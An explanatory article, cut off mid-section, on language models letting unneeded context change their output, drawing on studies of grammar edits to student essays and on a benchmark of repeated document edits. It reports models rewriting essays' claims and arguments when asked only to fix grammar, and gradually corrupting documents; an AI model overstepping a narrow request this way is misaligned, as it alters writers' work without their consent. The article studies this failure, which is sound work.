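# Over-reliance on provided context in language models: when related but unneeded documents change the output

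## What does it mean for a language model to rely too much on its context?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely too much on context when material that a task does not need changes their output. For example, a student might ask a chatbot to correct only the grammar of an essay, attach a teacher's feedback, and get back an essay that argues something slightly different. The same failure can affect answers to factual questions and replies that draw on what a user mentioned in an earlier conversation.

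A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers: instructions, the text to work on, attachments, retrieved pages and stored memories. Models need context for almost everything useful they do. For example, a chatbot cannot summarise a report without its text. Using context heavily is therefore not a fault in itself. Over-reliance refers only to the effect of an extra document, which is any material in the context that the task as instructed does not need.

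### How a model produces text, and where extra documents come from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From a sequence of tokens it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token, usually with some randomness. The software adds that token to the end of the sequence and the model repeats the calculation, until it produces a token that ends the answer. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

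$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $x_{<t}$ is every token before it. When a model answers a request, $x_{<t}$ consists of the context followed by the answer so far. The formula does not distinguish tokens the task needs from tokens it doesn't. An instruction, an essay and a page of notes form a single sequence, and any part of it can change the probability of the next token. The model learns any ability it has to select the relevant parts during training. This ability lies largely in components called attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

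Chat systems label the parts of their input. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives every message a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool (OpenAI, 2025). The role indicates where the text came from, but the text remains part of the model's computation.

Users add some extra documents by attaching a file or pasting notes below a request. Software adds others. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages that seem relevant to the request and adds them to the context for the model to use. Memory features insert facts from past conversations. Earlier turns of the current conversation usually stay in the context too. When a model works as an agent, the output of each search or program it runs also enters the context.

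Users often cannot see what has accumulated in the model's context. OpenAI's 2025 text acknowledges that they may not know about the system and developer messages in their own conversations. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, the software shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts the model still receives.

### A definition by comparison

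Let $x$ be the instruction, $s$ the text to work on and $d$ an extra document, and let $f$ stand for the model. Then the model should satisfy

$$f(x, s, d) \approx f(x, s) \quad \text{whenever the task does not need } d.$$

A language model relies too much on its context when a document $d$ changes its output, even though the right output would be the same without $d$.

The equality is only approximate for two reasons. First, the choice of tokens is partly random, so two runs on identical input can differ, and the comparison has to be between the outputs a model tends to give with $d$ and those it tends to give without it. Second, nearly any addition to the context will change some probabilities slightly. A change matters when it affects something the task holds fixed. For example, a grammar-only instruction asks for corrections to a text's language that leave its claims and argument as they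 are, so a changed claim matters much more than a different but equally correct comma.

Whether $d$ changed the output is a question of cause, which an experiment can answer. Whether the task needed $d$ is a question about the task, and no measurement of the model will settle it. The method that Sengupta and colleagues propose shows the gap well. They want to separate the parts of a context that are essential to an output from those merely associated with it, and they score each part $C_i$ by its conditional mutual information with the output $\hat{T}$:

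$$\Delta_i = I(C_i; \hat{T} \mid \mathcal{C}_{\setminus i})$$

$\Delta_i$ is the information that part $i$ gives about the output beyond what all the other parts give. Dividing each score by the sum of the scores gives that part's share. In a grammar correction, the essay should have a large share. An equally large share for the notes would suggest a problem, but the calculation is the same for both. "Essential" here means essential to the output the model produced, which may be wrong.

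The score can also miss an effect that comparing $f(x, s, d)$ with $f(x, s)$ would detect. If the context contains two exact copies of the same notes, each copy gets a score of zero, since the other already supplies everything in it. Sengupta and colleagues intend this, because they do not want repetition to inflate importance. But the two copies together may have changed the essay, and detecting that requires a run with neither of them.

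### Related material and needed material

Researchers have mostly described unneeded context as "irrelevant", meaning that it lacks the information needed to answer a question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, object that this term covers very different kinds of text. Suppose a model has to complete the sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". The correct answer is missing from the statements that Messi is a football player, that Japan is in Asia and that Greece is in Asia, and from Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence about colourless green ideas. All four therefore count as irrelevant, but one would expect them to affect the model's output differently.

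A document is topically related to a task if it is about the same subject. A task needs a document if the right output depends on it, so whether a document is needed depends on the instruction. For example, notes in favour of self-driving cars are related to an essay against them whatever the user asks for. Answering the strongest objections to the essay requires the notes, but fixing its grammar does not. A task can also need a document on an unrelated subject. An editor correcting the essay for a publisher may need the publisher's style sheet for every line.

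Search tools look for passages that resemble the request, so they can usually detect reliably only whether a document is related to the task. Retrieval systems therefore tend to supply some related documents that the task does not need.

It can also be hard to tell whether a task needs a piece of context. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the opening "In Argentina, people speak the language of", and its most likely continuations included "love" and "football". When they added a sentence in front saying that Russian is the primary language of Russia, the most likely continuations became "Spanish" and its relatives. The added sentence makes clear what kind of answer fits, which the opening alone had left open, but it contains no fact about Argentina. One could fairly say that the task needed this sentence, so "needed" cannot simply mean "contains the answer".

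### An invented example

A student writes this paragraph, which has two grammar errors:

> Self-driving cars should not be on public roads yet. A human driver can read a pedestrian's face, but the software in these cars have no such sense. When a crash happens, nobody know who should pay for it.

The student asks a model to correct the grammar and change nothing else. The context also contains the student's notes from a class debate, which favour self-driving cars: the software never drinks or sends text messages, and a no-fault insurance scheme could settle who pays. A correct edit turns "have" into "has" and "know" into "knows":

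> Self-driving cars should not be on public roads yet. Their software can't read a pedestrian's face the way a human driver can. When a crash happens, nobody knows who should pay for it.

An edit that imports the notes might look like this:

> Self-driving cars should not be on public roads until the law catches up. Their software can't read a pedestrian's face as a human driver can, although it never drinks or texts. When a crash happens, nobody knows who should pay, a problem that no-fault insurance could solve.

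Both versions correct both errors, so they would get the same score for grammar. The second reads well, perhaps better than the original, but it adds a concession to the other side, a solution to a problem the student had left open, and a condition on the opening claim. The insurance scheme and the remark about drinking almost certainly come from the notes. The new opening is harder to trace, because the model might have softened it even without the notes. Running the model without them is the way to find out.

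### Four failures that resemble it

If the model softens the opening just as often without the notes, the fault is over-editing, which means changing more of a text than the user asked. One edited essay is not enough to tell over-editing from over-reliance. Researchers who never test the model without the notes may attribute changes to them that it would have made anyway.

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions in a document, such as a web page, in the hope that a model will obey them. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority, so the model should ignore any commands in them unless a legitimate instruction delegates authority to them. The debate notes contain no commands, so a model could follow this rule and still carry the point about insurance into the essay. The distinction is less clear when users paste notes directly into a message,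 because the Spec treats instructions in a user's unquoted text as the user's own. A line such as "mention insurance" might then be a real request.

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the context and what the model learned in training, and sometimes the model should follow the context. In a 2025 Spec example about the population of Paraguay, OpenAI approves of an answer that uses a current estimate from a web search and marks as a violation one that gives the 2022 census figure from memory. Both sources address the question, so the model has to decide which to trust. The debate notes, by contrast, would not belong in a grammar correction even if they were accurate in every detail and matched what the model learned in training.

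In a long context, models can also overlook a passage that the task needs. This is close to the opposite error, but one long attachment could cause both. The model could overlook the instruction to correct only the grammar and add material from the attachment to the essay.

### What "should leave alone" rests on

The clearest reason not to change an essay's claims while correcting its grammar is that the writer asked only for grammar corrections. The essay also goes out under the writer's name, so the writer will have to answer for its claims. And a writer who expects only grammar corrections has little reason to check the argument again, so they may well miss a changed claim.

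OpenAI's 2025 Spec partly addresses this under the heading "Avoid overstepping". It includes a rule that a model asked to transform a text, for instance by translating or reformatting it, "should not change any aspects of the text" beyond those the user or developer asked to change. In one example, a developer asks for type annotations on a short function that finds the smallest number in a list. The function has a bug that makes it start from zero, so it gives the wrong answer for a list of positive numbers. The approved response adds the annotations and leaves the bug in place. A response that fixes the bug counts as a violation, even though it improves the code. In a chat with a person, the approved response makes the same minimal edit and then points out the bug below the code.

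OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, calls for models that "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand people's intentions, which gives context a larger role. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection titled "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

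The new text also limits how the model should use context. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions and reports that, under the added pages on context, the model should adjust to what it has without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. The ban on overriding details applies most directly to the student's essay. Mowshowitz also quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's own. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes a case under the new rules in which a user who has confided a pregnancy in a different conversation asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out, even if it is the reason for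 the change, because the message doesn't need it.

Anthropic's counterpart to the Spec, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's rules of action. Under an approach based on character, a model's restraint in editing would depend more on its judgment of what the writer asked for than on a specific rule about transformed text.

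These documents are standards and are weak evidence of how models behave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. The 2025 version contained the same admission.

### When the user may want the notes used

People seldom attach a file for no reason. A human editor who received an essay with a page of notes and the request "fix this up" might reasonably guess that the writer wanted help working the notes in. The definition above doesn't settle whether using the notes would be over-reliance in this case, because it is unclear whether the task needs them. The guess would be much less reasonable if the request were "Correct the grammar and change nothing else". It also matters who supplied the document. A file that the user chose to attach is some evidence of what the user wants,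 whereas a passage that a search step or a memory feature inserted mainly reflects how the software works.

In one example from the 2025 Spec, OpenAI asks the model to go beyond the literal request. A user who is fed up with a job plans to quit the next day and wants help with a resignation letter. The user has previously described saving for a home and keeping a stable income as top priorities. The approved response raises those priorities before drafting anything, and OpenAI marks the response that simply writes the letter as a violation. Writing the letter does not strictly require the savings plan, but the approved response raises the plan with the user and keeps it out of the letter to the employer, where it would do harm.

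The model can take the same approach with the essay by correcting the two verbs, leaving the argument alone, and mentioning below the text that the notes contain objections the essay does not answer, in case the student wants to address them. If the model is wrong about the notes' relevance, the student loses only a few seconds reading the comment. Changing the essay itself based on a wrong guess would do more harm, particularly if the student didn't notice. When the output goes straight into another program, however, the model should carry out the transformation without comment under the 2025 Spec.

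If the instruction is as loose as "improve this essay", comparing $f(x, s, d)$ with $f(x, s)$ can show that the notes changed the argument, but that change may be a reasonable response to the request. To show over-reliance, an experimenter has to word the instruction so that it rules out such changes.

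## Does a model asked to fix grammar change an essay's content when feedback is attached?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes close to comparing $f(x, s, d)$ with $f(x, s)$ on real student essays. In one experiment, three language models edited essays under several instructions, including a request for grammar corrections, with and without an expert's feedback in the context. For two of the models, attaching the feedback roughly tripled the measured change in meaning from grammar edits. It is less clear whether this was over-reliance, because that depends on whether the models had reason to treat the feedback as part of the request.

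### The essays, the feedback and the instructions

The essays come from ArgRewrite-v2, a public dataset of revisions by 86 university students. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, each student wrote an argument for or against self-driving cars, suitable for a local newspaper's opinion section. An expert then commented on the draft. Some comments dealt with wording and precision, others with claims, evidence and reasoning. The student wrote a second draft in response, so the dataset also records how each student used the comments when revising without a chatbot.

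Abdulhai and colleagues gave the first drafts to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, which are cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. (Their figures label the last one Claude 3.5 Haiku and an appendix calls it Claude Haiku 4.5, so the version is uncertain.) They used five instructions, modelled on what people had wanted from a chatbot in a separate study with 100 participants:

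- a general revision, to improve the essay comprehensively
- minimal edits, to make only necessary corrections
- a grammar edit, to correct surface errors
- completion, to finish an incomplete essay
- expansion, to develop the essay at greater length

The researchers describe the grammar edits as revisions that "fix surface errors without changing content", but the prompt the models received did not prohibit changes to content. The prompt for minimal edits did not restrict changes to meaning either. It specified a similar word count, which a model could keep while replacing every claim in the essay.

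Abdulhai and colleagues attached the feedback to test a responsible way of using a chatbot, in which a person writes the essay first and then asks for edits guided by careful comments. They also expected the comments to reduce the models' tendency to make essays alike. They did not set out to study over-reliance on context, and their comparison of grammar edits with and without feedback is in an appendix.

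### Two ways to measure an edit

The first measure uses an embedding model, a neural network that converts a text into a long list of numbers. Training adjusts the network so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a point in a space with many dimensions, and the distance between two points indicates how much two texts differ. If $e(s_i)$ is the point for essay $i$ and $e(s_i')$ the point for its edited version, the average semantic shift over the 86 essays is

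$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{86}\sum_{i=1}^{86} \operatorname{dist}\big(e(s_i),\, e(s_i')\big).$$

Abdulhai and colleagues used two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and a small open one called MiniLM. They plotted the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the essays vary most, and drew each edit as an arrow from the old version to the new one. Long arrows mean large changes, and arrows that all point the same way mean the edits are making the essays more alike. A shift has no natural unit, so a value of 0.04 means little on its own, and values from different embedding models are not comparable.

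The second measure ignores meaning and counts words. Let $P(w)$ be the share of the original essay's words that are the word $w$, and $Q(w)$ the same share in the edited essay. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

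The divergence is 0 when both versions use the same words equally often and 1 when they have no word in common. Suppose ten words in a 100-word text each occur once, and an editor replaces them with ten words that are new to the text. The divergence is then exactly 0.1. Some software reports the square root of this quantity, so published values are safer for comparing editors than for estimating the percentage of words replaced.

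Neither measure detects a changed claim directly. "The benefits outweigh the risks" and "the risks outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, so their word-count divergence is 0. An embedding model takes word order into account but may still place the two sentences close together because they share a subject and vocabulary. Conversely, an edit that rephrases every sentence without changing any claim will have a high word-count divergence and probably produce some semantic shift too.

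In one essay from the appendix, the student changed the argument more than gpt-5-mini did, but the model changed more of the wording. The student's first draft weighs both sides and ends wary of self-driving cars. The second draft comes out against them and adds a new argument about lost jobs, but copies most of the old sentences unchanged. In its grammar edit, gpt-5-mini keeps the wary position but rewords nearly every sentence. One of the study's main claims, which Abdulhai and colleagues repeat on their project page, is that models shift essays further than people do even when asked only for grammar edits. Part of that difference probably comes from rephrasing.

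### What attaching the feedback did

Without feedback, the three models' grammar edits shifted the essays by similar amounts, as measured with Gemini embeddings: 0.010 for claude-haiku, 0.012 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.013 for gpt-5-mini. With the feedback attached, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-5-mini shifted the essays much more.

| Model | Shift without feedback | Shift with feedback | Difference | Ratio |
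|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 0.013 | 0.042 | 0.029 | 3.2 |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 0.012 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 2.8 |

Because the published values are rounded, the ratio of the shift with feedback to the shift without it could be anywhere from about 3.1 to 3.4 for gpt-5-mini and from 2.6 to 2.9 for gemini-2.5-flash. For both models, the shift without feedback is about a third as large. That smaller shift includes the legitimate corrections as well as any over-editing.

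The differences in the table understate what the feedback may have done. Each shift is a distance from the original essay, whereas the definition of over-reliance compares the two edited versions with each other. Call the edit without feedback $a$ and the edit with feedback $b$. If the distance is an ordinary straight-line distance, the triangle inequality gives

$$|\operatorname{dist}(s, b) - \operatorname{dist}(s, a)| \;\le\; \operatorname{dist}(a, b) \;\le\; \operatorname{dist}(s, b) + \operatorname{dist}(s, a).$$

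On average, then, gpt-5-mini's two versions of an essay would be between 0.029 and 0.055 apart, and gemini-2.5-flash's between 0.021 and 0.045. The distance is at the lower limit if the feedback pushed each essay further in the direction the model was already taking it, and larger if the feedback changed that direction. Even if the two shifts had been equal, the feedback could still have had an effect, because the two edits could have moved the essay equally far in different directions.

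This is fairly good evidence that the attached feedback caused the difference. Both conditions used the same essays and instruction, so each essay served as its own comparison. Averaging over 86 essays removes much of the random variation between runs, and the effect had the same direction and roughly the same size in both models.

### What changed in the essays

Abdulhai and colleagues give an example in which claude-haiku, asked to fix grammar, altered a student's conclusion. The student had argued that America is perhaps not ready for self-driving cars "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". In the edited version, America is not ready "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The model reversed the comparison but kept the claim that America is not ready, so the reason now contradicts the claim. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the country will be ready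 once it can introduce the cars efficiently. No grammatical error in the original sentence required these changes.

The appendix prints complete grammar edits by gpt-5-mini, and two of them change the argument in several places. One student concludes that self-driving cars will be more of a hindrance to society than a help. In the edited version, they are "likely" to be a hindrance "in the near term", and the essay now recommends that cautious testing continue. The model also added a thesis statement to the opening paragraph and a new argument that human drivers respond to complex cues that current AI struggles to interpret.

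The other student supports self-driving cars and writes that car insurance may eventually fade away and traffic incidents could cease. In the grammar edit, insurance premiums "would likely change" and the number of crashes could fall substantially. The edit also replaces the student's condition that most people on the road would have to use the technology before it could succeed with worries about hacking, software failures and lost jobs. It adds a closing summary, and the essay grows from about 400 words to about 490. The minimal edit of the same essay is shorter, at about 330 words, but it changes the student's price of up to $100,000 a vehicle to "tens of thousands of dollars".

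Both students' essays end up closer to a cautious middle position. Abdulhai and colleagues say the models steer essays towards support for self-driving cars, which fits the first edit better than the second.

The researchers do not label these examples as produced with or without feedback, so the examples alone cannot show that feedback caused the changes. But the students wrote their second drafts in response to the expert's comments, so those drafts hint at what the comments said. In revising the essay in favour of self-driving cars, the student added that "there may be opposition" and gave drivers' fear of a malfunction as a reason. The grammar edit also adds a passage on people's worries, presented as the reason many resist a rapid transition, while the minimal edit has no such passage. In the essay against the cars, the student's second draft and the grammar edit both follow a quotation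 about hackers with an explanation of what a hacker could do with a car. The minimal edit mentions malicious interference only in passing. The most likely explanation is that the expert asked both students to develop these points and that gpt-5-mini had the comments in its context. But objections and hacking are also obvious additions to an essay about self-driving cars, and a model might have added them unprompted.

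Abdulhai and colleagues write that grammar edits frequently changed an essay's conclusion, but they give examples instead of a count. The essays in the appendix can't be used to estimate the frequency either, because they chose them to represent different styles of student writing.

### Misusing the feedback or following it

The feedback caused a larger shift, but the study leaves it unclear whether the task needed the feedback. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the feedback as further instruction about how to revise the essay, and in their abstract the task is to revise an essay "based on the human-written feedback". The abstract of a related conference presentation, *How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, uses the same phrase. Described this way, the feedback is part of the request. A model given an essay, a request to correct its grammar and an expert's advice to strengthen the second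 argument might reasonably treat the advice as an instruction too. The invented debate notes in the earlier example, by contrast, contain no advice about the essay.

The grammar prompt makes this reading easier because it did not tell the models to leave all claims unchanged. They could follow the expert's advice without violating an explicit prohibition.

Still, "correct the grammar" is a narrow request. A human proofreader with the same comments would probably apply those about word choice and leave those about evidence to the student. Few would rewrite the student's conclusion. Some of the changes are also hard to explain as following anyone's instructions. For example, claude-haiku reversed the perks and the cons, which left the sentence making less sense than before, and it is hard to imagine an expert's comment that would justify this.

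The study gives good evidence that the feedback changed the grammar edits, but weaker evidence that it should not have. The models were at least poor at sticking to a narrow task when the context contained broader advice. A user who attaches a teacher's comments for reference but wants only the commas fixed would have the same problem.

Abdulhai and colleagues also tried only one kind of document, feedback that was about self-driving cars, addressed to the essay's writer, and full of suggested changes. The larger shift could come from the suggestions, the subject matter, or just the extra text in the context. Separating these would take runs with other documents, such as comments on a different student's essay.

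### Why the same feedback reduced other changes

For general revisions, by contrast, Abdulhai and colleagues report that feedback reduces the shift. They also counted words that a standard emotion dictionary links to feelings such as trust, joy and fear. In both general revisions and minimal edits, the models increased emotional language more without the feedback than with it. Human revisers typically changed the density of such words by less than 5%.

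These findings are compatible with the grammar result if the models were acting on the comments. A model asked to improve an essay comprehensively tends to rewrite everything in its usual style, and comments narrow its changes to specific points. A request to correct grammar already limits the changes, so the same comments add to them. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the pattern better than the idea that any additional text makes a model stray further from the original. If that were true, the general revisions should have strayed further too, though the models were already changing so much that there may have been less left to change.

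The minimal-edit instruction sounds almost as narrow as the grammar instruction, yet feedback reduced the emotional shift under it. Feedback may introduce new arguments while reducing the model's tendency to use emotive words, which would increase the semantic shift and decrease the emotional shift.

For a general revision, which does need the feedback, attaching it seems to keep the result closer to what the student wrote. The grammar result therefore doesn't mean that writers should always withhold feedback from a model. The risk arises when the instruction is narrower than the material that comes with it.

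### Over-editing without any extra document

Models also change more than they should when given only the text and an instruction. In the general revisions with feedback, word-count divergence from the first draft was typically between 0.2 and 0.3 for the students and averaged 0.476 for claude-haiku, which diverged least of the three models. For gpt-5-mini it was nearly triple the human level, and many essays exceeded 0.7. Even under the minimal instruction, the models used 40 to 87% more adjectives and 31 to 56% fewer pronouns than the students. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings of answers may encourage such rewriting.

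Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, measured over-editing by models that received no feedback, notes or information about the writers. They used 656 essays by 328 college students learning English in ten Asian countries and regions. The students wrote about whether college students should have part-time jobs and whether restaurants should ban smoking. Professional proofreaders had already edited every essay. Sung and colleagues gave the unedited originals to ChatGPT-4o and two small open models, Llama3.1-8b and Deepseek-r1-8b, with a prompt to edit errors and inappropriate wording until the essays were fully intelligible.

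The human proofreaders increased the number of distinct words per essay by an average of 0.6, compared with about 20 for ChatGPT-4o and about 17 each for Llama3.1-8b and Deepseek-r1-8b. ChatGPT-4o's versions were only about six words longer than the originals, and the other two models' versions were shorter, so the models were mostly replacing plain or repeated words with new ones. They also inserted adjectives, changing "the social problem" to "a significant social problem", for example, while the proofreaders added hardly any. The three models made similar changes to the same essays, which suggests that the tendency is not specific to one company's model.

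Some of these substitutions changed what the student meant. For example, a model changed one student's "I often can smell" to "I often catch a whiff", which implies a brief, faint smell. The student was complaining about smoke in restaurants and may not have meant that it was either brief or faint. Sung and colleagues did not systematically compare the meanings of the originals and the edits, so their study shows extensive rewording but only a few examples of altered meaning.

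The comparison with human proofreaders is also uneven. The proofreaders were told not to rewrite the essays, add content or change their organisation. Sung and colleagues designed the models' prompt to match the proofreaders' instructions but left out these prohibitions, which may explain some of the difference. The proofreaders also differed from one another. When all five edited the same eight essays, the average number of words they changed ranged from 40 to almost 60. There is no single correct amount of editing to measure a model against, but the proofreaders were consistent enough in limiting their changes to vocabulary that the models' behaviour stands out.

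These models therefore normally reword text in this way when asked to proofread, and a grammar edit that swaps plain words for elegant ones is not evidence that an attachment influenced it. But over-editing does not account for the effect of feedback in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, because the runs without feedback also include over-editing and shifted only about a third as much as the runs with feedback.

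### An earlier finding about surrounding words

Researchers already knew that grammar corrections can depend on text unrelated to the error. *RobustGEC* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that correctly changed "I like play basketball" to "I like playing basketball". Given "He loves play basketball", the system left the same error in place. Given "I like play hockey", it corrected the verb but also changed the sport to ice hockey.

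To test this on a larger scale, Zhang and colleagues collected 5,000 sentences, most of them from learners' essays or an English examination in China. Annotators with English degrees wrote five variants of each, changing words that had no bearing on the errors. They were not allowed to add errors or alter the existing ones, and they made 1.29 changes per sentence on average. A system passed a case if it made the same corrections in the original and all five variants.

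None of the five systems passed half the cases. GECToR, a specialised system that predicts individual edits instead of writing out a new sentence, did best with 46.8%. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo, April 2023) did worst with 20.5%. Scores are higher when each variant is compared separately with its original, at 86.9% for GECToR and 75.2% for ChatGPT, because one inconsistent variant no longer fails the whole case. Zhang and colleagues set ChatGPT to choose the most probable token at every step, so random choice is unlikely to explain its inconsistency. They suspected that the systems relied more on accidental associations between words than on grammar. Training GECToR further to give the same output at the unchanged positions raised its pass rate by 15.1 percentage points.

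The changed words in these tests were part of the sentence the system had to correct, not extra documents. The models are also old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Like the later experiment on student essays, this one changed something the correction should not depend on and checked whether the correction changed too. A stray word in the same sentence was enough to disrupt the 2023 systems. Abdulhai and colleagues found a comparable sensitivity, across a whole essay, to a separate document that could be read as a request.

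The three models in the experiment are well behind the best available in late 2026, and a stronger model might be better at correcting only the grammar. Proofreading scores do not settle whether it would be. Revise's *Which LLM is the best proofreader?*, a benchmark from a company that sells writing software, tests recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on texts seeded with errors. The models correct the texts with find-and-replace tools, which should discourage wholesale rewriting because a model has to select each passage it changes. The main score is the share of seeded errors that a model finds and fixes, so a changed conclusion would not lower it.

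## Do unneeded files damage documents over a long series of edits?

In the essay experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, each model edited a text once. At work, people may give a model the same document many times, along with the other files in its folder. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested this with the DELEGATE-52 benchmark. Four GPT models each made 20 edits in a row, with and without related files that no edit needed. The final documents scored about 3 to 8 points out of 100 lower when the files were included. Most of the damage also occurred without the files, and the test does not show whether anything from them ended up in the documents.

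### Edits that undo each other

Researchers usually score an edit by comparing it with a correct version, but writing these versions by hand for thousands of edits would be expensive. Laban and colleagues instead paired every edit with its inverse. For example, a model might convert the amounts in a ledger to euros and then convert them back. A perfect model would return the original document, so any difference in content counts as damage.

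Let $s_0$ be the original document, $d$ the unneeded files, and $x_j^{\rightarrow}$ and $x_j^{\leftarrow}$ the instructions for the $j$-th edit and its inverse. One round trip is then

$$t_j = f(x_j^{\rightarrow}, s_{j-1}, d), \qquad s_j = f(x_j^{\leftarrow}, t_j, d).$$

The next round trip starts from $s_j$, so damage carries over. The reconstruction score after $k$ interactions, or $k/2$ round trips, is

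$$\mathrm{RS@}k = \operatorname{sim}(s_0, s_{k/2}),$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is 1 for documents with the same content and 0 for documents with nothing in common. The published scores run from 0 to 100.

Each step runs in a new session, so the model cannot copy the original from an earlier turn. Laban said in VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* that the models "do not know whether a task is a forward or backward step".

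DELEGATE-52 has 310 of these test cases, which Laban and colleagues call work environments. They cover 52 fields, including accounting, Python programming, crystallography and cooking. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten pairs of edits, and a set of unneeded files. The main test chains ten round trips. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs, so some pairs repeat.

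The researchers wrote a separate scoring program for each field, because embedding distances and model judges agreed only moderately with scores based on a document's structure. The recipe program weights ingredients at 40%, steps at 40% and tips at 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, but rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. A score of 75 therefore means a document has lost a quarter of its points under its field's scoring rules, not necessarily a quarter of its text.

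A model could get a perfect score by returning every document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps. It labeled 93.8% of them as full or partial attempts to follow the instruction, and 16.7% as only partial. A partial edit is probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

The method works only for edits with one right result in each direction. It could not test the student's grammar correction, because no reasonable instruction would tell a model how to put the student's mistakes back. But precise edits make it much easier to decide whether a file was needed than with the essay feedback.

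### A ledger and five files it doesn't need

One environment contains an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one pair of edits, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category and then merges them into a single ledger in chronological order. Other edits split the ledger by the person reimbursed, convert the amounts to euros, or rewrite it in Beancount, a different accounting format.

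If the model drops a payment while splitting the ledger, the merge cannot bring it back, so the score falls. But if the model puts a travel payment in the food file, the merge may return it to its place by date, and then the mistake would not lower the score. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how well content survives a pair of edits, and that a high score does not guarantee that the first edit was good.

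The context for the Hack Club edits also includes the organisation's chart of accounts, which lists the categories it uses to record money, its policy on reimbursing expenses, and three other documents. Across the benchmark, distractors total 8,000 to 12,000 tokens per environment, which is more than the text to edit. The files are real documents on related subjects, much like those a search tool might retrieve.

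To check that the distractors did not interfere with the edits, Laban and colleagues had a language model read each environment's instructions alongside all its files. It looked for five problems:

- a distractor with the same filename as a file in the task
- content so similar that a model could work it into the edit
- an instruction that could apply to a distractor, such as "merge all CSV files"
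- a distractor that gives away part of the right result
- a distractor that changes how the set of files should be understood

When the check flagged a real problem, the researchers rewrote the instruction to name the files exactly, deleted the distractor or, as a last resort, deleted the edit. They then ran the check again.

The language model that did this check may have missed some cases. For example, someone sorting expenses by category might naturally consult a chart of accounts, and a model might rename a category to match it. The check also made the test easier than working with many real folders, because it removed the files that a model could most easily confuse with the document. An office folder might well contain such files, like last year's ledger or an old draft.

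### Scores with and without the files

Laban and colleagues ran the full series of edits again without the distractors for four models, all from OpenAI.

| Model | After 2, with files | After 2, without | After 20, with files | After 20, without | Gap after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 93.4 | 66.1 | 74.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8 | 94.1 | 60.5 | 67.0 | 6.5 |
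| GPT 4.1 | 88.9 | 88.1 | 49.5 | 52.3 | 2.8 |

After two interactions, only GPT 5.1 shows a gap of more than one point. GPT 4.1 scored slightly higher with the files after two, four and eight interactions, although the paper's caption says that removing them helps every model in every round. Differences this small are probably due to chance. Laban and colleagues attributed differences of a few points to sampling noise in a smaller experiment with one environment per field, and the main runs have about six times as many environments.

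From the tenth interaction onwards, all four models scored higher without the files at every measurement. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because each score includes all the damage from earlier interactions. But the final gaps for the three newer models are large and similar enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance.

Most of the damage occurs even without the unneeded files. GPT 5.4 loses 28.5 points with them and 22.2 without, so they account for a little over a fifth of its loss. The share is about a quarter for GPT 5.2, a sixth for GPT 5.1 and a twentieth for GPT 4.1. GPT 4.1 may show the smallest effect because it damages the documents so badly without the files that there is less left to damage.

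In the main experiment, which always included the distractors, 19 models from six companies lost an average of 50 points over 20 interactions. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about 25. These losses reflect long editing in general, and only the comparison in the table isolates the effect of the distractors.

### How small losses grow

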